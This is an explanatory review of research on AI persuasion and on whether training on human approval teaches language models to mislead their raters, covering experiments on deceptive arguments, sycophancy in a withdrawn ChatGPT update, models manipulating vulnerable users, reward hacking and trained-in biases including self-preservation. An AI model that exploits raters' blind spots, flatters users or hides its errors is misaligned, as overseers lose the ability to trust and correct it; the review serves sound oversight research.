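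Volume may explain less of the AI's lead over canvassers in the donation experiment. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), an earlier project by several of the same researchers, found that effects on attitudes and behaviour can be unrelated, and that conversations packed with information are less good at getting people to act. The researchers therefore told the AI in the donation experiment to explain what a donation would concretely achieve. Participants rated it above the canvassers on all seven fundraising techniques they were asked about, including getting them to plan and to commit. The researchers didn't test a slowed AI in this experiment, so it is unclear how much of its lead would have remained.

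In September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations, 2,782 of the participants who had discussed policy rated the same issues again. AI's effect on them had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% interval 0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. Donations from a new £1 bonus showed no lasting effect of persuasion.

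AI's persuasive effect therefore fell to about a seventh of its original size. In the 2025 experiments, roughly 60% of the effect was gone after one month, so most of the loss probably comes early. It is still unknown whether the effects of repeated conversations would add up.

The fading of persuasive effects over time protects voters more than it protects people who rate AI outputs. A voter may talk to a chatbot in March and vote in November. A rater gives a verdict within minutes of reading the answer, and developers then train the model on that verdict, which doesn't change if the rater has second thoughts the following week.

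### Covert and open persuasion

The participants in these experiments had all agreed to a conversation that someone else had set up. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested something closer to ordinary use. They randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups and gave them a chatbot for eight weeks. One group's chatbot covertly argued against the user's own view of an economic policy whenever the topic came up. The second group had an ordinary chatbot, and the third had an ordinary chatbot followed by a single, openly persuasive conversation.

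Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, which amounts to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. A single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 percentage points.

Part of the reason is probably exposure. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, separate persuasion into two steps, receiving a message and then accepting it. If an open conversation persuaded 21 of every 100 people who had it, but only one person in 20 would choose to have it, it would persuade about 1 in 100 of the whole population. The covert chatbot had a similar problem, because it had to wait for users to bring up the policy.

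Models may also persuade less when they aren't instructed to persuade. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models explicitly instructed to argue a side clearly shifted people's positions, while models without such instructions had no detectable effect. In the voice experiment, conversations moved opinions even without persuasive instructions, so the effect of instructions may depend on the format or the topic.

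Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably exaggerate the danger to democracy. Tadepalli (2026) goes further in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, arguing that persuasion in studies has not carried over to the real world at all. Simon (2026) argues more mildly, in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, that AI's persuasive ability may be hard to turn into influence. The eight-week experiment is the strongest evidence for this view because it measured opinions directly. The lack of visible campaigns is weaker evidence, because successful covert persuasion would be hard to spot.

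This reassurance mostly doesn't apply to raters, who have to read what a model writes. When a model defends its own answer, though, it doesn't state that the defense is meant to change the rater's mind. Users of the covert chatbot might never raise the topic, while users of the open one gave it their full attention. Neither arm of the experiment tested the rater's situation, which combines full attention with hidden influence.

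### A limit on any persuader

People happen to have limited reading time and memories that fade, which limits how much they can be influenced. Economists have also derived a limit that applies to any persuader, however clever, as long as the person it is trying to persuade is rational.

In *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011), Kamenica and Gentzkow ask how much a persuader can gain just by choosing what information someone gets. Their example is a prosecutor who chooses which investigation to carry out before a judge decides the case. The same mathematics applies when an AI model chooses what information its rater gets.

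Suppose a rater knows that 300 of a model's 1,000 answers are right but not which ones, and she approves any answer she is at least 50% confident is right. With no more information, she approves none, because each answer has only a 30% chance of being right. If she learns exactly which answers are right, she approves those 300.

A model can get more approvals by choosing a check that all 300 right answers pass, along with 300 of the 700 wrong ones. Half of the 600 answers that pass are right, so the rater is 50% confident in each and approves them all. She does so even though she knows the model picked the check to win her approval.

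No other check can get the model past 600. On average, at least half of the answers she approves have to be right, otherwise she wouldn't be 50% confident in them, and there are only 300 right answers to go round. The general formula is:

largest share approved = share of answers that are right / confidence the rater requires

Here it gives 0.3 / 0.5 = 60%. With full information she would have approved 30%, so evaluator influence accounts for the other 30.

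This is a true ceiling because the model's cleverness doesn't appear in the formula. However, the formula includes the share of right answers, which rises as models improve. The table's last column gives the false positive rate, the share of wrong answers that the rater accepts as right.

| Right answers in 1,000 | Confidence required | Most she approves | Wrong answers among them | False positive rate |
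|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 50% | 600 | 300 | 43% |
| 300 | 90% | 333 | 33 | 5% |
| 600 | 90% | 667 | 67 | 17% |
| 900 | 90% | 1,000 | 100 | 100% |

A stricter rater approves far fewer wrong answers. But as the model gets better, each wrong answer is mixed in with more right ones. Once 90% of the answers are right, a rater who requires 90% confidence will approve every answer unless she sees evidence against it, so the model only has to keep that evidence from her to get a wrong answer approved. Even a rational rater can therefore miss a larger share of the mistakes as the model improves, although there are fewer of them.

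Raters can become stricter because wrongly approving an answer is worse for them. Matthew Robertson extends the example to a judge who especially dislikes convicting an innocent person. Suppose a correct verdict is worth 1 to the rater, wrongly rejecting an answer is worth 0, and wrongly approving one is worth −2. She then needs to be 75% confident that an answer is correct before she approves it, and the largest share of answers the model can get approved falls from 60% to 40%.

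### When the assumptions fail

Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the persuader can choose the check but can't fake its result. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* covers cases in which the persuader can sometimes replace the honest report with any message, and the audience can't tell when. Suppose our model can fake 20% of the results. Then 140 of the 700 wrong answers pass that way. The model can choose a stricter check for the rest, so that 300 wrong answers still pass in total and it still gets 600 approvals. If it can fake more than three-sevenths of the results (about 43%), too many wrong answers pass for the rater to be 50% confident in an answer that passes, so she rejects them all.

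Faking results therefore never raises the limit when the rater is rational and knows how often the model cheats. *Bayesian persuasion*, a post by an economist on the forum LessWrong, raises the more practical objection that probably no one could list all the possible states of the world in most real situations. This matters a good deal for a rater who has to judge whether an essay is insightful, but less for one who only has to decide whether an answer is right or wrong.

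The limit does rise if the rater thinks too highly of the model. *Bayesian persuasion with heterogeneous priors*, by Alonso and Câmara, covers persuaders and audiences who start with different beliefs. Suppose the rater believes 400 of the 1,000 answers are right, when only 300 are. She will then accept a check that passes every right answer and two-thirds of the wrong ones. She approves about 767 answers, of which only 39% are right. If she believes 500 are right, she approves all 1,000 without any check.

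The rater's most damaging mistake is to misunderstand how the model selected the evidence. Suppose every answer has ten steps. In a right answer all ten are sound, and in a wrong one five are faulty. The model explains three sound steps and leaves out the rest. If the rater thinks it picked those three at random, she reasons that all three would be sound in a wrong answer only one time in 12, and she becomes 84% confident that the answer is right. If the model explains five sound steps, she becomes 99% confident. But the model can find five sound steps in any of its answers, so she approves all 1,000. A rater who understood that the model picks only sound steps would learn nothing from the explanations and approve none of the answers.

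People in the experiments with human experts behaved more like the rater who is fooled. If an AI can produce 37 claims for whichever side it has to argue, the number of claims should do little to persuade a rational listener. But the participants, who didn't know they might be talking to such an AI, were more persuaded the more claims they heard.

Telling people that an AI wrote the text probably isn't enough to correct this. *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing* (Hedrih, 2026) describes an experiment in which more than 1,500 Americans read messages about public policy. The messages moved their views by almost 10 points. Most participants believed the labels, but messages labelled as AI-generated were just as persuasive as those labelled as written by a human expert. Readers learned from the labels only who had supposedly written the message,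 but the rater in the example needs to know what the model left out.

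## Does persuading the public carry over to misleading evaluators?

Most persuasion experiments so far have asked people for their political opinions. A rater instead decides whether an answer is correct or a piece of work is well done. The table lists the main differences and how each would probably change a model's influence.

| Political persuasion experiment | Rating work | Likely effect on influence |
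|---|---|---|
| No agreed right answer | Often a right answer | Lower, if the rater can check it |
| Members of the public, paid to take part | Sometimes experts, paid for accuracy | Lower |
| One conversation | Thousands of outputs | Lower, if raters find out which ones were wrong |
| Several minutes on one issue | Little time for each output | Higher |
| A partner who openly argues for a side | An answer that may not look like persuasion | Higher |

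People could also be easier to persuade when a question has a right answer. Many people are attached to their political opinions, but hardly anyone minds giving up a belief about whether a billiard ball is smoother than a scale model of the Earth. Experiments that used questions like this are a better guide to how easily evaluators can be misled than experiments on political opinions.

### A quiz with money at stake

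Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, recruited 1,242 people online. Most of them took a quiz of ten two-choice questions about trivia, common illusions and future events, and could earn money for accuracy. Some took the quiz alone. Others chatted while taking it with Claude 3.5 Sonnet or with a human persuader, who could earn money by getting them to choose a particular answer. The persuader was randomly assigned to argue for the right answer or the wrong one. Those who chatted knew that their partner might be a person or an AI, and that its input might not be helpful.

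| Quiz taker's partner | Accuracy when the partner argued for the right answer | Accuracy when the partner argued for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Paid human | 78.0% | 62.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 55.1% |

People who took the quiz alone got 70.2% right. Claude therefore helped more than the human persuaders when it argued for the right answer and did more harm when it argued for the wrong one. Its deceptive arguments raised the share of wrong answers from about 30% to 45%, which also lowered the quiz takers' pay because it depended on accuracy. In a second experiment, deceptive arguments from another model, DeepSeek v3, cut accuracy from 75.3% to 57.8%.

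Claude misled some people even though they were paid for correct answers. But they chose the wrong answer it argued for only 46% of the time, and some of them would have chosen it anyway.

Claude's confident wording may explain part of its advantage over the human persuaders. Liu and colleagues compared several features of the chats, and only the use of words like "absolutely" and "completely" clearly helped to explain the advantage. Claude also wrote about five times as many words as the humans did, but length no longer had a clear effect once the analysis included the other features. DeepSeek used confident words even more often than Claude but was less persuasive overall, so confident wording can't be the whole explanation.

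### How a good record hides a mistake

A rater who works with the same model for months will form a view of how reliable it is. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested how an AI adviser's track record affects people's judgment. Participants first answered 30 questions on physics, probability, logic and general knowledge. Each then discussed five of the questions with an AI adviser, which argued for an answer the researchers had assigned. On the first four, the adviser was always right for some participants and always wrong for others. On the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant, and the researchers recorded how often people switched to its answer.

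In the first two experiments, the participant felt unsure about the fifth question, and the adviser was right about it half the time. In the third, the participant had answered the fifth question correctly with great confidence, so the adviser was always wrong. Some participants learned the correct answer after each conversation and others didn't.

| Fifth question | Told the correct answers? | Switched after four right answers from the adviser | Switched after four wrong answers from the adviser |
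|---|---|---|---|
| Participant unsure | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| Participant unsure | No | 90% | 89% |
| Participant sure and correct | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| Participant sure and correct | No | 38% | 48% |

Two-thirds of people let the adviser talk them out of a correct answer they had been sure of when they could see that it had been right four times, compared with only about a fifth when they could see that it had been wrong four times. A more capable model will usually have a better record of being right, so its remaining mistakes could become more convincing even if it gets no better at arguing, as in the calculation for a rational rater.

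Comparing an adviser that is always right with one that is always wrong is extreme. A fourth experiment, which used GPT-5 and told participants the correct answers, made a less extreme comparison and found that 90% switched after four right answers, compared with 55% after two right and two wrong.

Without feedback, the adviser's record had no clear effect, since the gap between 38% and 48% could easily be chance. People seem to have trusted the adviser from the start and lost that trust only when someone told them the adviser was wrong. This is a problem for rating, because developers can give raters that feedback only when they already know the right answer, and they rely most on human judgment when they don't know it.

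Liu and colleagues found more evidence of learning. Claude's lead over human persuaders was about 13 points on the first question and shrank by about one point with each further question, mainly because quiz takers increasingly resisted its wrong arguments. Those who had confidently rejected a wrong argument also followed Claude less often afterwards.

The results may differ partly because Liu's quiz takers knew more about their questions. They got 70% right on their own, while the students in Jones's first three experiments got about half right, no better than guessing. Jones and colleagues also didn't pay people for accuracy, so their participants had less reason to look for mistakes. Neither project went beyond ten questions, so it is hard to say how wary a rater would be after a thousand.

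### Expertise and explanations

In Jones and colleagues' study, participants who claimed more expertise in physics, logic and probability answered more questions correctly at first, but they were no better at resisting the adviser. Only 3% described themselves as advanced, so this is weak evidence about professionals. Participants who enjoy thinking hard about problems were somewhat harder to persuade.

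Being sure of the right answer did protect people. Among participants who were 50% confident, the AI was about as persuasive arguing for a wrong answer as for a right one. At 90% confidence, it was about 17 points more successful when it argued for the right answer. A specialist should benefit from this, but only on questions where her confidence is justified. In these experiments, 45% of the answers people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

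In many real decisions, an AI gives a recommendation and explains it without any back-and-forth. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 people to judge from a short profile whether a student would pass a class, or whether someone earned more than a certain amount. Everyone saw GPT-4o's prediction, and some also saw an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

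The explanations made no significant difference to accuracy. People who saw a neutral explanation followed the AI more often than people who saw only its prediction, but more persuasive styles didn't raise the rate further. The extra agreement came at least as much from cases where the AI was wrong as from cases where it was right. The explanations seem to have made people more willing to agree with the AI but no better at judging when it was right.

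This is some of the best evidence against a simple carry-over from persuasion to misleading evaluators, because the researchers made the explanations more persuasive in style and people's accuracy barely changed. But the most persuasive versions contained exaggerated and manipulative language, which may have put readers off. Participants could also see the profile and learned after each decision whether they had been right. The explanations were for the model's real predictions, and the researchers had not told it to mislead anyone.

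In *Plausibility as Failure*, Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) studied something closer to ordinary rating work by having people evaluate answers from several models over three rounds. As the tasks became denser, the evaluators relied more on how an answer looked and accepted well-written answers that contained errors. They also tended to blur separate criteria, such as correctness and relevance. The researchers changed both the scoring forms and the tasks between rounds, so density may not be the only cause. Still, the pattern is what one would expect from raters with too little time to check everything.

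### One advocate or two

A rater who reads a model's answer and the model's defence of it sees only one side of the argument. Researchers call this arrangement *consultancy*, in which one advocate, who may be wrong, argues for an answer and a judge decides whether to believe it. In *debate*, two advocates argue for opposing answers and the judge picks one. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept a single model's answer is in the same position as a judge in a consultancy.

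*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) compared consultancy, in which one AI advocate argues for an answer, with debate, in which two argue for opposing answers. The questions were about science-fiction stories that the advocates could read but the judges couldn't, although a tool showed the judges whether each quotation was genuine. In consultancy, the advocate argued for the wrong answer half the time. Human judges got 60% of the questions right with no advocate, 78% with consultancy and 88% with debate.

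The researchers then made the advocates more persuasive, for example by having them draft several arguments and submit the one that another model predicted a judge would prefer. Judges became less accurate as single advocates became more persuasive, but more accurate as debaters did. The judges here were AI models, mainly GPT-4-Turbo.

A little arithmetic shows why a single persuasive advocate can do harm. Let *a* be the share of right answers that the judge accepts and *b* her false positive rate. If the advocate is right half the time:

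accuracy = ½ × a + ½ × (1 − b) = ½ + (a − b) / 2

If the judge accepts 90% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones, her accuracy is 75%. If a more persuasive advocate raises these shares to 95% and 60%, her accuracy falls to 67.5%. An advocate who always persuaded her would leave her at 50%. Judges already accept most right answers, so more persuasiveness has more room to raise their acceptance of wrong answers than of right ones. Consistent with this, Khan and colleagues found that single advocates improved more at defending wrong answers than right ones.

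In a debate, both sides become more persuasive together, so the outcome depends on which side gains more. Khan and colleagues measured this with Elo ratings, a chess system in which a player who leads by *d* points wins with probability 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)). The same model had a higher rating when it defended right answers than when it defended wrong ones, and this gap was wider for more persuasive models. If the gap grew from a hypothetical 100 points to 200, the side with the right answer would win 76% of debates instead of 64%.

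The most likely reason is that an opponent can bring up what the other side left out. Human judges' mistakes in consultancy most often came from failing to get the advocate to produce the key quotations. In a debate, the opponent has a strong incentive to produce them.

Debate also has limits. Khan and colleagues note that if there were no way to verify quotations, a debater defending the wrong answer could invent a different story. Both debaters also came from models trained to be fairly honest, and models that try to deceive might behave differently.

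### What newer experiments with human judges found

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested 507 people on little-known scientific and technological developments, with Claude Opus 4.5 as the advocate. About half the participants started with a false belief about the topic. Reading a debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while talking to a single advocate left it roughly unchanged (51.3% before, 48.8% after).

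These results favour debate, but less strongly than they first appear. The judges who read a debate started about 10 points below the comparison group, which gave them more room to improve, and finished only about 9 points above it. With roughly a hundred people in each condition, a final gap of that size could be due to chance. Even after reading a debate, judges were wrong about two times in five.

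*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports a similar pattern for claims about COVID-19. Debate improved human judges' accuracy by 6.9 points, while consultancy lowered it by 1.3.

The benefit may depend on the advocates knowing something the judge doesn't. Carro and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Kenton and colleagues, who gave judges and advocates the same information. With models as judges, debate didn't consistently do better than letting the judge answer alone.

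Another objection is that these experiments make consultancy look worse than it is in practice. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) notes that consultancy is a weaker baseline when the advocate is forced to defend wrong answers. Real models are usually right far more than half the time, and a persuasive adviser who is usually right can be useful.

Average accuracy can rise while raters get worse at catching mistakes, as the quiz results illustrate. If the persuaders had argued for the right answer 90% of the time and people had responded to right and wrong arguments as they actually did, quiz takers would have scored about 80% with Claude and 76% with a human. They would have done better with Claude even though its wrong arguments misled more people. This matters for training because each mistake a rater accepts rewards the model for making it.

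Most rating is closer to consultancy than to debate. Even when a rater compares two answers in reinforcement learning from human feedback, neither answer responds to the other. Both usually come from the same model and may contain the same error, which nobody then points out. To protect the rater as a debate opponent would, the model writing the second answer would need a reason to attack the first and evidence against it.

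### The missing measurement

To test the growth premise directly, researchers would have to vary the model's capability and measure how often expert raters accept its wrong outputs. None of the studies described here does both.

Khan and colleagues varied how persuasive the advocates were, but the judges in those tests were models. Carro and colleagues used human judges but only one advocate model. Liu and colleagues tested two models on ordinary people, but in separate experiments with partly different questions, so we can't tell which model was more misleading. Marusich and colleagues changed the style of GPT-4o's explanations without changing the model. None of these studies measured how experts' false positive rate changes as models improve, which is the central quantity in the argument about raters.

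Some indirect evidence suggests that stronger models are harder to judge. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* describes a 2025 comparison of four oversight games in which AI models oversaw other AI models. In all four, oversight succeeded less often as the overseen system became stronger.

Jones and colleagues used GPT-4.5 in their first three experiments and GPT-5 in the fourth. On the questions that all four experiments shared, GPT-4.5 conceded in 4.6% of the conversations where it had to defend a wrong answer, while GPT-5 never conceded. Conceding matters because people who initially disagreed with the AI ended up accepting its assigned answer in only 8% of the conversations where it conceded, compared with 71% of the others. But the participants and procedures also changed between experiments, so the difference between the two models is only a hint that newer models are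 better at defending wrong answers.

In a direct test, researchers would give experts work from several generations of models, on tasks where the researchers know the correct answers, and pay the experts for accuracy. They would then report the false positive rate for each generation, meaning the share of wrong answers that the experts accepted as correct. They would need to set the time limit carefully, since an expert with a whole day may catch errors that a rater with five minutes would miss.

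The false positive rate could rise even if the models became no more persuasive, because better models make fewer mistakes and the ones that remain are probably harder to spot. To separate the two causes, the researchers could show some experts only the model's answer and others the answer with its explanation. Jones and colleagues made a similar comparison in their third experiment. Simply being told that a wrong answer was correct persuaded 17% of people to give up an answer they had been confidently right about, while a conversation persuaded 42%.

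The experts would also need to judge mistakes the models made on their own. In most of the experiments with human judges, the AI defended wrong answers because the researchers had told it to. Raters mostly see errors nobody asked for, and how convincingly a model defends those depends partly on what its training has rewarded.

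## Does training on approval teach models to mislead their raters?

Training on ratings can make a model's outputs more misleading even if nobody asks the model to persuade anyone. A rating is the answer's quality plus the rater's error, and training makes highly rated answers more common whichever of the two raised the rating. This is selected influence, which also produced the claw that only seemed to grab the ball. Unlike a company that bribes its regulator, a model can benefit from its raters' mistakes without spending any money.

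### Keeping the best-rated answer

Suppose a model writes 16 answers to the same question, a rater scores them, and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. Reinforcement learning has a similar effect, spread over many small updates. Suppose also that answer quality follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The rater's errors follow a separate bell curve with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 0.5, so she is right on average for good and bad answers alike.

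The highest of 16 draws from a bell curve is about 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, on average. The ratings have a standard deviation of √(1² + 0.5²), or about 1.12, so the winning answer's rating is about 1.97 points above the average. Part of that gain is error:

error's share of the gain = (spread of error)² / [(spread of quality)² + (spread of error)²]

Here the share is 0.25 / 1.25, or a fifth. The winning answer really is 1.58 points better than the average answer, and the rater overrates it by 0.39. The table shows what happens if the answers vary less in quality.

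| Spread of quality | Spread of error | Gain in rating | Gain in quality | Overrating | Error's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.97 | 1.58 | 0.39 | 20% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.25 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 50% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.88 | 0 | 0.88 | 100% |

The rater overrates the winning answer by more in each successive row, even though she is equally error-prone in all three and the model is no better at persuading her. Answers vary less in quality when a model becomes very reliable, so its influence can grow with capability even if its persuasive skill doesn't. Something similar happens when a task is so hard that the model can only guess, because training can still teach it to sound right but can't teach it to be right more often.

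The growth in this example has a limit. Even if quality doesn't vary, the rater overrates the top-rated of 16 answers by only 0.88 points on average. Choosing from 1,000 answers would raise that to 1.62. A larger batch is also more likely to contain rare tricks. If one answer in 1,000 contains a trick that completely fools the rater, the chance of finding at least one such answer is less than 2% in a batch of 16 and 63% in a batch of 1,000.

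Some rating errors are more useful to a model than others. A reward model trained on thousands of ratings mostly averages out random errors, such as a rater clicking the wrong button, but it learns the errors that raters repeat, such as overrating confident answers. Raters also underrate good work they don't notice, so training rewards a model for drawing attention to its good work. That is harmless unless it takes effort away from the work itself, as when a programmer spends an afternoon on a progress report instead of fixing a bug.

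### Testing it on people

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training on approval teaches models to mislead human raters. They gave 7-billion-parameter models a reading task and a programming task, and compared people's verdicts on the models' work before and after reinforcement learning.

In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The 35 evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, could read the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and they could write tests and run it. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts.

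The researchers used two reward models for the reading task, one trained on people's verdicts on similar arguments and the other on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models. In a pilot of the programming task, evaluators usually wrote two or three simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests in the dataset.

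| Task and reward | Rise in approval (points) | False positive rate before | False positive rate after | Rise (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, verdicts on similar arguments | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% | 24.1 |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% | 23.5 |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% | 18.3 |

Evaluators approved more of the models' answers after training, but the models' accuracy barely improved. In the reading task with the first reward model, evaluators were wrong about the trained model's answers 58.5% of the time, which is worse than chance. Wen and colleagues calculated false positive rates only from questions that both versions of a model got wrong, so the rise in those rates can't be because the trained model failed on harder questions.

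The evaluators' comments suggest how the trained models misled them. Both versions of the reading model invented evidence, but the untrained version's inventions were sometimes nonsensical, and it might start by defending one answer and end up defending the other. The trained version was more consistent. One of its arguments included made-up economic statistics, which an evaluator cited as a reason for agreeing. The trained programming model wrote programs that were harder to read, so evaluators had to rely on tests, and the faulty programs often passed every test the evaluators wrote. This happened even though evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the untrained model's and wrote slightly more tests for them.

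When the researchers rewarded models for being correct instead, the models got more answers right and misled people far less often when they were wrong. The increase in misleading answers therefore came from the flawed reward. The models stayed the same size throughout, so the experiment provides evidence about training but little about scale.

### The dispute over the training setup

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argued in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2025) that bugs in the training setup may have caused much of the effect. They had planned to build on the original work, but checked the code after noticing that each of their copies of the reading model almost always gave the same answer, either A or B.

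They found that the training program had cut each story to 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average length. GPT-4o judged that 86% to 89% of the shortened stories contained too little information to show which answer was right. So the model could seldom work out the right answer, and the reward model, which never saw the story, couldn't detect whether it had. Training could improve little except how right the model sounded, as in the bottom row of the table of spreads.

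The problems were milder in the programming task. The training program cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the model's programs to 384 tokens. Chandna and colleagues suspect this limit encouraged the dense code that evaluators found hard to read.

They then reran the reading task with the Chatbot Arena reward model. The original setup reproduced the earlier pattern: the reward rose during training while accuracy fell slightly. Next they gave both the model and the reward model the full story, which required replacing Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, a newer model that could read texts of that length. They also had the model reason before answering and rewrote the reward model's instructions. With these changes, accuracy rose from about 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed near 50%.

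The missing text may not be the whole explanation. When Chandna and colleagues shortened the stories again while keeping most of their other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The newer model or the new instructions must also have made some difference, but the researchers lacked the computing power to find out which.

Wen and colleagues replied that the flaws in the reward models were intentional. They argued that real raters can't check a long article in a few minutes, so a reward model that doesn't see the article imitates the supervision a model might actually get. They also said that shortening texts is common outside the best-funded companies, and that nobody had told the models to deceive or rewarded them for it. Their critics responded that the paper presented the setup as standard practice without mentioning these choices.

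The human evaluators did accept more wrong answers from the trained models, but the critique makes the 24-point rise a poor guide to ordinary training. The experiment is best read as a test of what happens when the reward is almost unrelated to correctness. Such rewards are probably rare when raters judge summaries of short emails, and more common when they judge long legal analyses.

The repaired experiment used no human judges. The model was still wrong 28% of the time, and nobody has measured whether people found those mistakes more convincing than before. Chandna and colleagues also reran only one of the three settings, so the programming result has had no similar test.

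### When the raters are users

Companies also collect ratings from the people who use their products, and the best-known failure of approval training came from those ratings. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update that had made the model too agreeable. According to The Nuanced Perspective's *Reinforcement Learning 101*, the model confirmed wrong answers, agreed with whatever position the user took, and opened its replies with flattery. Researchers call this tendency to tell people what they want to hear *sycophancy*.

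OpenAI later explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The company's tests before release didn't measure sycophancy. Users in a trial seemed to like the new version, while some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, and OpenAI sided with the users. Approval thus misled the company both in training the model and in deciding to release it.

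Flattery is more effective at winning good ratings from users than from paid annotators. An annotator usually judges an answer to someone else's question, follows written guidelines, and may lose work if her verdicts are poor. A user judges a reply about his own essay or marriage, has no guidelines, and rates only when he feels like it. His thumbs-up may be a sincere and accurate sign that he enjoyed the reply, but a developer makes an error by treating it as a measure of how good the advice was.

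Chandna and colleagues make the same distinction. They accept that training on user feedback has produced misleading models in real products, but doubt that Wen's experiment shows how much training on annotators' feedback does the same. Carroll, Marcus Williams and others had already studied user feedback in a 2024 experiment with simulated users. Their models learned to manipulate the users who were vulnerable to it and behaved normally with everyone else, even when only 2% were vulnerable. A developer who spot-checked a few conversations would probably have missed the manipulation.

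The flattery in the ChatGPT update was much easier to spot. Anyone who chatted with the model could see it, so OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days. Users would complain less about a model that had learned to make subtle errors look right, because they would notice fewer of its errors.

### What spreads along with quality

A rater can judge every pair of answers correctly and still reinforce a bias. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) demonstrated this in *Alignment Tampering* with a model that, when a prompt included the phrase "can you", gave either a good answer containing the word "AI" or a poor one without it, about equally often.

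GPT-4.1, standing in for human raters, ranked the model's answers for helpfulness and harmlessness. The researchers paired the best answer to each prompt with the worst. Only the best answer mentioned AI in 41% of the pairs, and only the worst did in 0.12%. A survey of human raters gave similar figures, 36% and 1.3%.

When two answers had similar content, GPT-4.1 preferred the one without the word "AI" 79% of the time. But the reward model trained on GPT-4.1's rankings gave the higher score to the answer with "AI" 77% of the time. The rankings recorded which answer was better but not why, so the reward model learned to reward the word as well as the quality.

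Choosing the best-scored of 16 answers then raised the share that mentioned AI from 20% to 60%, and reinforcement learning raised it to nearly 100%. Hahm and colleagues also built models with nine other, more troubling biases, including promoting Tesla, claiming that one sex is superior, and trying to preserve the model's own existence. Choosing the best-scored answers made all nine more common. When the researchers removed the link between quality and bias, the bias didn't become more common.

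The raters picked the better answers and weren't misled, but the reward model that stood in for them went wrong. The researchers deliberately built the link between quality and bias into their models, so the experiment shows what training does with such a link but not how often one arises by accident.

Even a grader that makes no mistakes can spread a bad habit. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) found this with a very small model in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*. They trained the model on multiple-choice arithmetic and rewarded it only for correct answers. Each question came with a hint, such as "Another person suggested D". The hint was right 10% of the time in some training runs and up to 90% in others.

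The researchers then tested the models on 512 questions with wrong hints. Models trained on hints that were right at least half the time followed almost every wrong one. No part of the reward was specifically for following hints, but training reinforced it because following them earned reward more often than guessing, which is right only 25% of the time with four options.

Soubki and colleagues describe this with an equation that biologists use for natural selection, the Price equation. For a trait that anyone can read off an output, such as agreeing with a hint, it reduces to:

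change in the trait's average level = covariance(how much more likely training makes an output, how strongly the output shows the trait)

Suppose half of a model's answers follow the hint. If an update makes those answers 20% more likely and the rest 20% less likely, the covariance is 0.1, and the share that follows the hint rises from 50% to 60%. The equation works the same way whether the trait earned the reward or accompanied something that did. So any trait that influences evaluators by making an answer's mistakes harder to see will spread if it tends to appear in highly rated answers.

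How fast a behaviour spreads also depends on how common it already is. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a formula for predicting which behaviours reinforcement learning will strengthen, based on the share of outputs that show the behaviour before training starts and the extra reward those outputs earn. The model's developers compared such predictions with the results of 318 training runs. By their formula, a behaviour found in half of a model's outputs gains about 25 times as fast as an equally well-rewarded one found in 1%. A misleading habit could therefore stay rare for much of a training run and then spread quickly, so its absence early on is only mildly reassuring.

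### Do larger models exploit their reward models more?

If the growth premise holds for selected influence, larger models should gain more from the flaws in their reward models. The classic test, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton at OpenAI, found that they didn't. The researchers needed far more verdicts than people could give, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of human raters. They trained smaller reward models on its verdicts, then optimized language models to score well with the smaller reward models.

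The score from the smaller reward model kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and later fell. When the researchers simply picked the best-scored of many answers, the gold score followed a simple curve:

gold score = d × (α − β × d)

Here *d* measures how far selection has moved the outputs from what the original model would write, α is how much each step helps at first, and β is how quickly the benefit wears off. The gold score peaks at *d* = α / 2β, and optimizing beyond that point makes the answers worse.

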